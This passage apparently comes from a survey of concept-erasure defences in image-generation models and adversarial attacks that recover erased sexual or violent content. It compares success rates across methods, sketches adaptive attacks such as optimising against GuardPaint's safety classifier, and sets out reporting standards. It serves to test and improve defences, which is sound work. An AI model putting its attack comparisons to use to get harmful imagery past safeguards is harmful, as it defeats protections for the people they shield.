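The next table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, which should stay high. The two versions of ESD edit different weights. RECE and STEREO search for inputs that still produce the concept and then erase it for those inputs too. Gradient ascent and task vectors are meant to make the concept less likely throughout the model.

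| Erasure method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Noise probe | Completion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified concept editing | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, denoiser | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
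| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Textual inversion recovers the erased concept 58% of the time from RECE and under 1% from gradient ascent, although RECE looks almost as strong as gradient ascent when tested only with UnlearnDiffAtk. Both attacks follow gradients through the erased denoiser, so masked gradients can't fully explain why UnlearnDiffAtk fails on RECE. It probably fails because it has to find real tokens that produce the concept, whereas textual inversion learns an embedding directly. The 58% therefore applies only to an attacker who runs the model and can feed it that embedding.

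The noise probe beat UnlearnDiffAtk on four of the seven methods, including both versions of ESD, without using gradients. But it keeps the best of many pictures, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts. It also needs access to the latents during generation, so it isn't a black-box attack.

Completion recovered the concept from STEREO 21% of the time, while no other test exceeded 7%. The half-finished picture contains some information about the concept, but that isn't enough by itself, because the gradient-ascent model turned the same pictures into the concept only 3% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that some methods steer the model away from a concept but leave its knowledge of the concept largely intact, while others come closer to destroying that knowledge. The second group also damages unrelated concepts more.

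### Attacks adapted to the defence

The checks above use existing attacks. An adaptive attack takes the particular defence into account, which matters most when the defence adds a component that older attacks were not designed to handle.

*UnHype* (2026) describes such a defence. An extra network takes CLIP's single vector for the whole prompt and computes adjustments to the image model's weights from it. *UnHype* argues that small changes to a prompt barely move this vector, so the network keeps suppressing the concept. The paper tests the defence with UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell on 95 prompts. An adaptive test would also search for prompts that change this vector, since the defence depends on its staying nearly the same.

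GuardPaint adds a classifier that inspects unfinished pictures and triggers repairs. Dhoot and colleagues tested it against five existing attacks. In a separate test, the classifier detected 78% of pictures with sexual content and 89% of those with violence. An adaptive attack would include the classifier's score in its loss to find pictures the classifier misses. Without a test against such an attack, the results only show how well GuardPaint works against attackers who don't know it is there.

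A weak attack also makes it hard to measure how much a defence helps. MMA-Diffusion has a 4.25% success rate on FLUX.1-dev, so even a perfect defence could lower that rate by at most 4.25 percentage points.

### Erasure methods trained against attacks

Receler (Huang et al., 2023) was an early attempt to build an attack into the erasure process. It leaves the original denoiser unchanged and inserts small networks after the cross-attention layers, adding 0.37% to the model's parameters. Training alternates between searching for embeddings that bring the concept back and training the small networks to suppress it again.

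In tests on ten everyday objects, this adversarial training reduced the share of pictures that still showed the erased object from 26% to 18% when prompts described it in other words. Image quality stayed about the same, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better here) of 14.1 for Receler and 14.3 for the original model on 30,000 ordinary captions.

Huang and colleagues also tested Receler against P4D, a white-box attack, and Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack. For sexual content, P4D succeeded 31% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 1%, but for violent content Ring-A-Bell succeeded 59% of the time. Receler trains against a loss like P4D's, so it should resist P4D best. The result for violence shows that its resistance doesn't extend to every concept.

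AdvUnlearn puts adversarial prompts into the erasure loss. *AEGIS*, from February 2026, compares it with Receler and other methods on sexual content. The paper's own method, also called AEGIS, searches for an embedding near the centre of the whole concept, rather than erasing a single word, and trains the model away from that embedding. It also limits how far the model's weights move, to preserve other content. The table gives attack success rates and two measures of image quality. A higher CLIP score means pictures match their prompts better.

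| Erasure method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% | 17.6 | 0.294 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 | 0.290 |
| Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% | 17.3 | 0.297 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 | 0.287 |
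| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 | 0.303 |

SalUn resists all three attacks, but its FID is twice the original model's. STEREO's FID is close to normal, but its pictures match their prompts worst of all, so one quality measure isn't enough. This result agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that STEREO damages unrelated concepts. Attacks succeed least often against AEGIS, which loses little quality by either measure.

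Whether an attack is white-box or black-box does not reliably indicate its strength. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both have white-box access, yet P4D succeeds against STEREO 46% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk only 14%. RECE would look strong if the black-box attack Ring-A-Bell were the only test.

AEGIS needs a further test. During training, it repeatedly searches for prompts that make the erased model's predictions match the intact model's. P4D has the same objective, so AEGIS's good results against P4D are against an attack much like the one used in training. Of the three attacks in the table, only Ring-A-Bell searches without the denoiser's predictions. A search like BEAP, which rewrites whole prompts and scores the pictures, would be a more demanding test.

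The figure for AdvUnlearn also depends on which part of the model the defence changes. AEGIS applied every method to the denoiser to make the comparison fair, but AdvUnlearn can retrain the text encoder instead. This may be why it was the strongest defence in the tests of ICER.

Receler's results vary even more between papers. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 65% of the time in the AEGIS comparison and 19% in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, while Ring-A-Bell succeeded 20% and 1% of the time. The AEGIS comparison seems to include only prompts that worked on the original model, since both white-box attacks reach 100% on that model. Harder test prompts would explain some of the gap. Success rates depend on the prompts, settings and judge, so these should be checked before comparing rates from different papers.

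*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests another method, CASE, more broadly, attacking it through prompts, learned embeddings and changes to the sampling process. CASE had the lowest attack success rates against UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, tied for the lowest against a noise probe, and had the second-lowest against learned embeddings. The paper also applies CASE to SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, but with a different category of concept, so those results don't show that the resistance to attack carries over.

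### What transfer tests show about closed systems

Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a closed system, so the best available test is often whether an attack developed on another model transfers to it. *RT2I-Bench*, a benchmark by Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026), compares attacks by how often they succeed, how well they transfer between models and how easy they are to notice. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the image systems tested.

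The benchmark also produced a set of prompts that work on a wide range of systems. Of these, 1,439 cause misaligned or targeted outputs, meaning that the picture doesn't match the prompt or shows something the attacker chose, and another 173 cause toxic outputs. The benchmark therefore mostly measures failures to follow instructions, such as drawing a dog when the user asked for a bicycle, and a high score is weaker evidence about harmful content.

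If a prompt found by attacking one model also works on a closed system, it proves that the closed system can fail in that way and that an attacker doesn't need its weights to find the failure. A prompt that doesn't transfer proves very little, because it may depend on details of the model it was found on. A search on the closed system itself might still succeed.

How researchers choose prompts also affects the success rate. If a benchmark keeps only prompts that fool at least four of five models, the average success rate on those five models will be at least 80%, even if the original attack rarely worked. A fair estimate of transfer requires testing the prompts on models that weren't used to choose them.

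A fixed list of prompts also becomes less informative when a provider changes its model. If the success rate falls from 60% to 20%, the new model may be more robust, or it may have a different text encoder. The provider may also have trained on the published prompts or blocked them, in which case new prompts from the same attack could work as well as before. To find out what changed, testers need to rerun the search on the new version and record the date. RT2I-Bench makes this easier because researchers can add new attacks and models to it.

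### What a robustness claim should state

Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks by success rate, transfer, query budget, the perplexity of the prompts, and the ability to evade defences. Readers also need to know who or what judged the results, and how often the model would have failed without the attack. A robustness claim should therefore state at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
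| Components held | Every part of the victim the attacker had, including its filters, and any related model |
| Guidance | What the search tried to improve, and which models supplied the signal |
| Budget | Gradient steps, images and attempts per prompt, and how much of the prompt the attacker could change |
| Judge | The classifier or people who decided what counted as success, and whether that classifier also guided the search |
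| Baseline | Success with unchanged prompts, and with random changes given the same number of attempts |

Papers can run the same attack with different budgets. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* runs P4D with UnlearnDiffAtk's settings, which let it change at most five tokens instead of its usual 16. A low success rate with five tokens doesn't show that a model would resist the attack with 16.

The test prompts also need checking. Jin and colleagues found that the labels in I2P, a data set used in many of these experiments, sometimes differ from people's judgement of the same items.

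A full claim about UnlearnDiffAtk's test on a model with churches erased might read: "With the erased model's weights and target images from the intact model, a search guided by the denoising error recovered churches for 30 of 50 prompts. For each prompt, the search could add three tokens and take up to 2,000 gradient steps. A separate image classifier judged the pictures. The unchanged prompts produced churches in 7 of the 50 cases." The claim would still lack a result for prompts with random tokens added.
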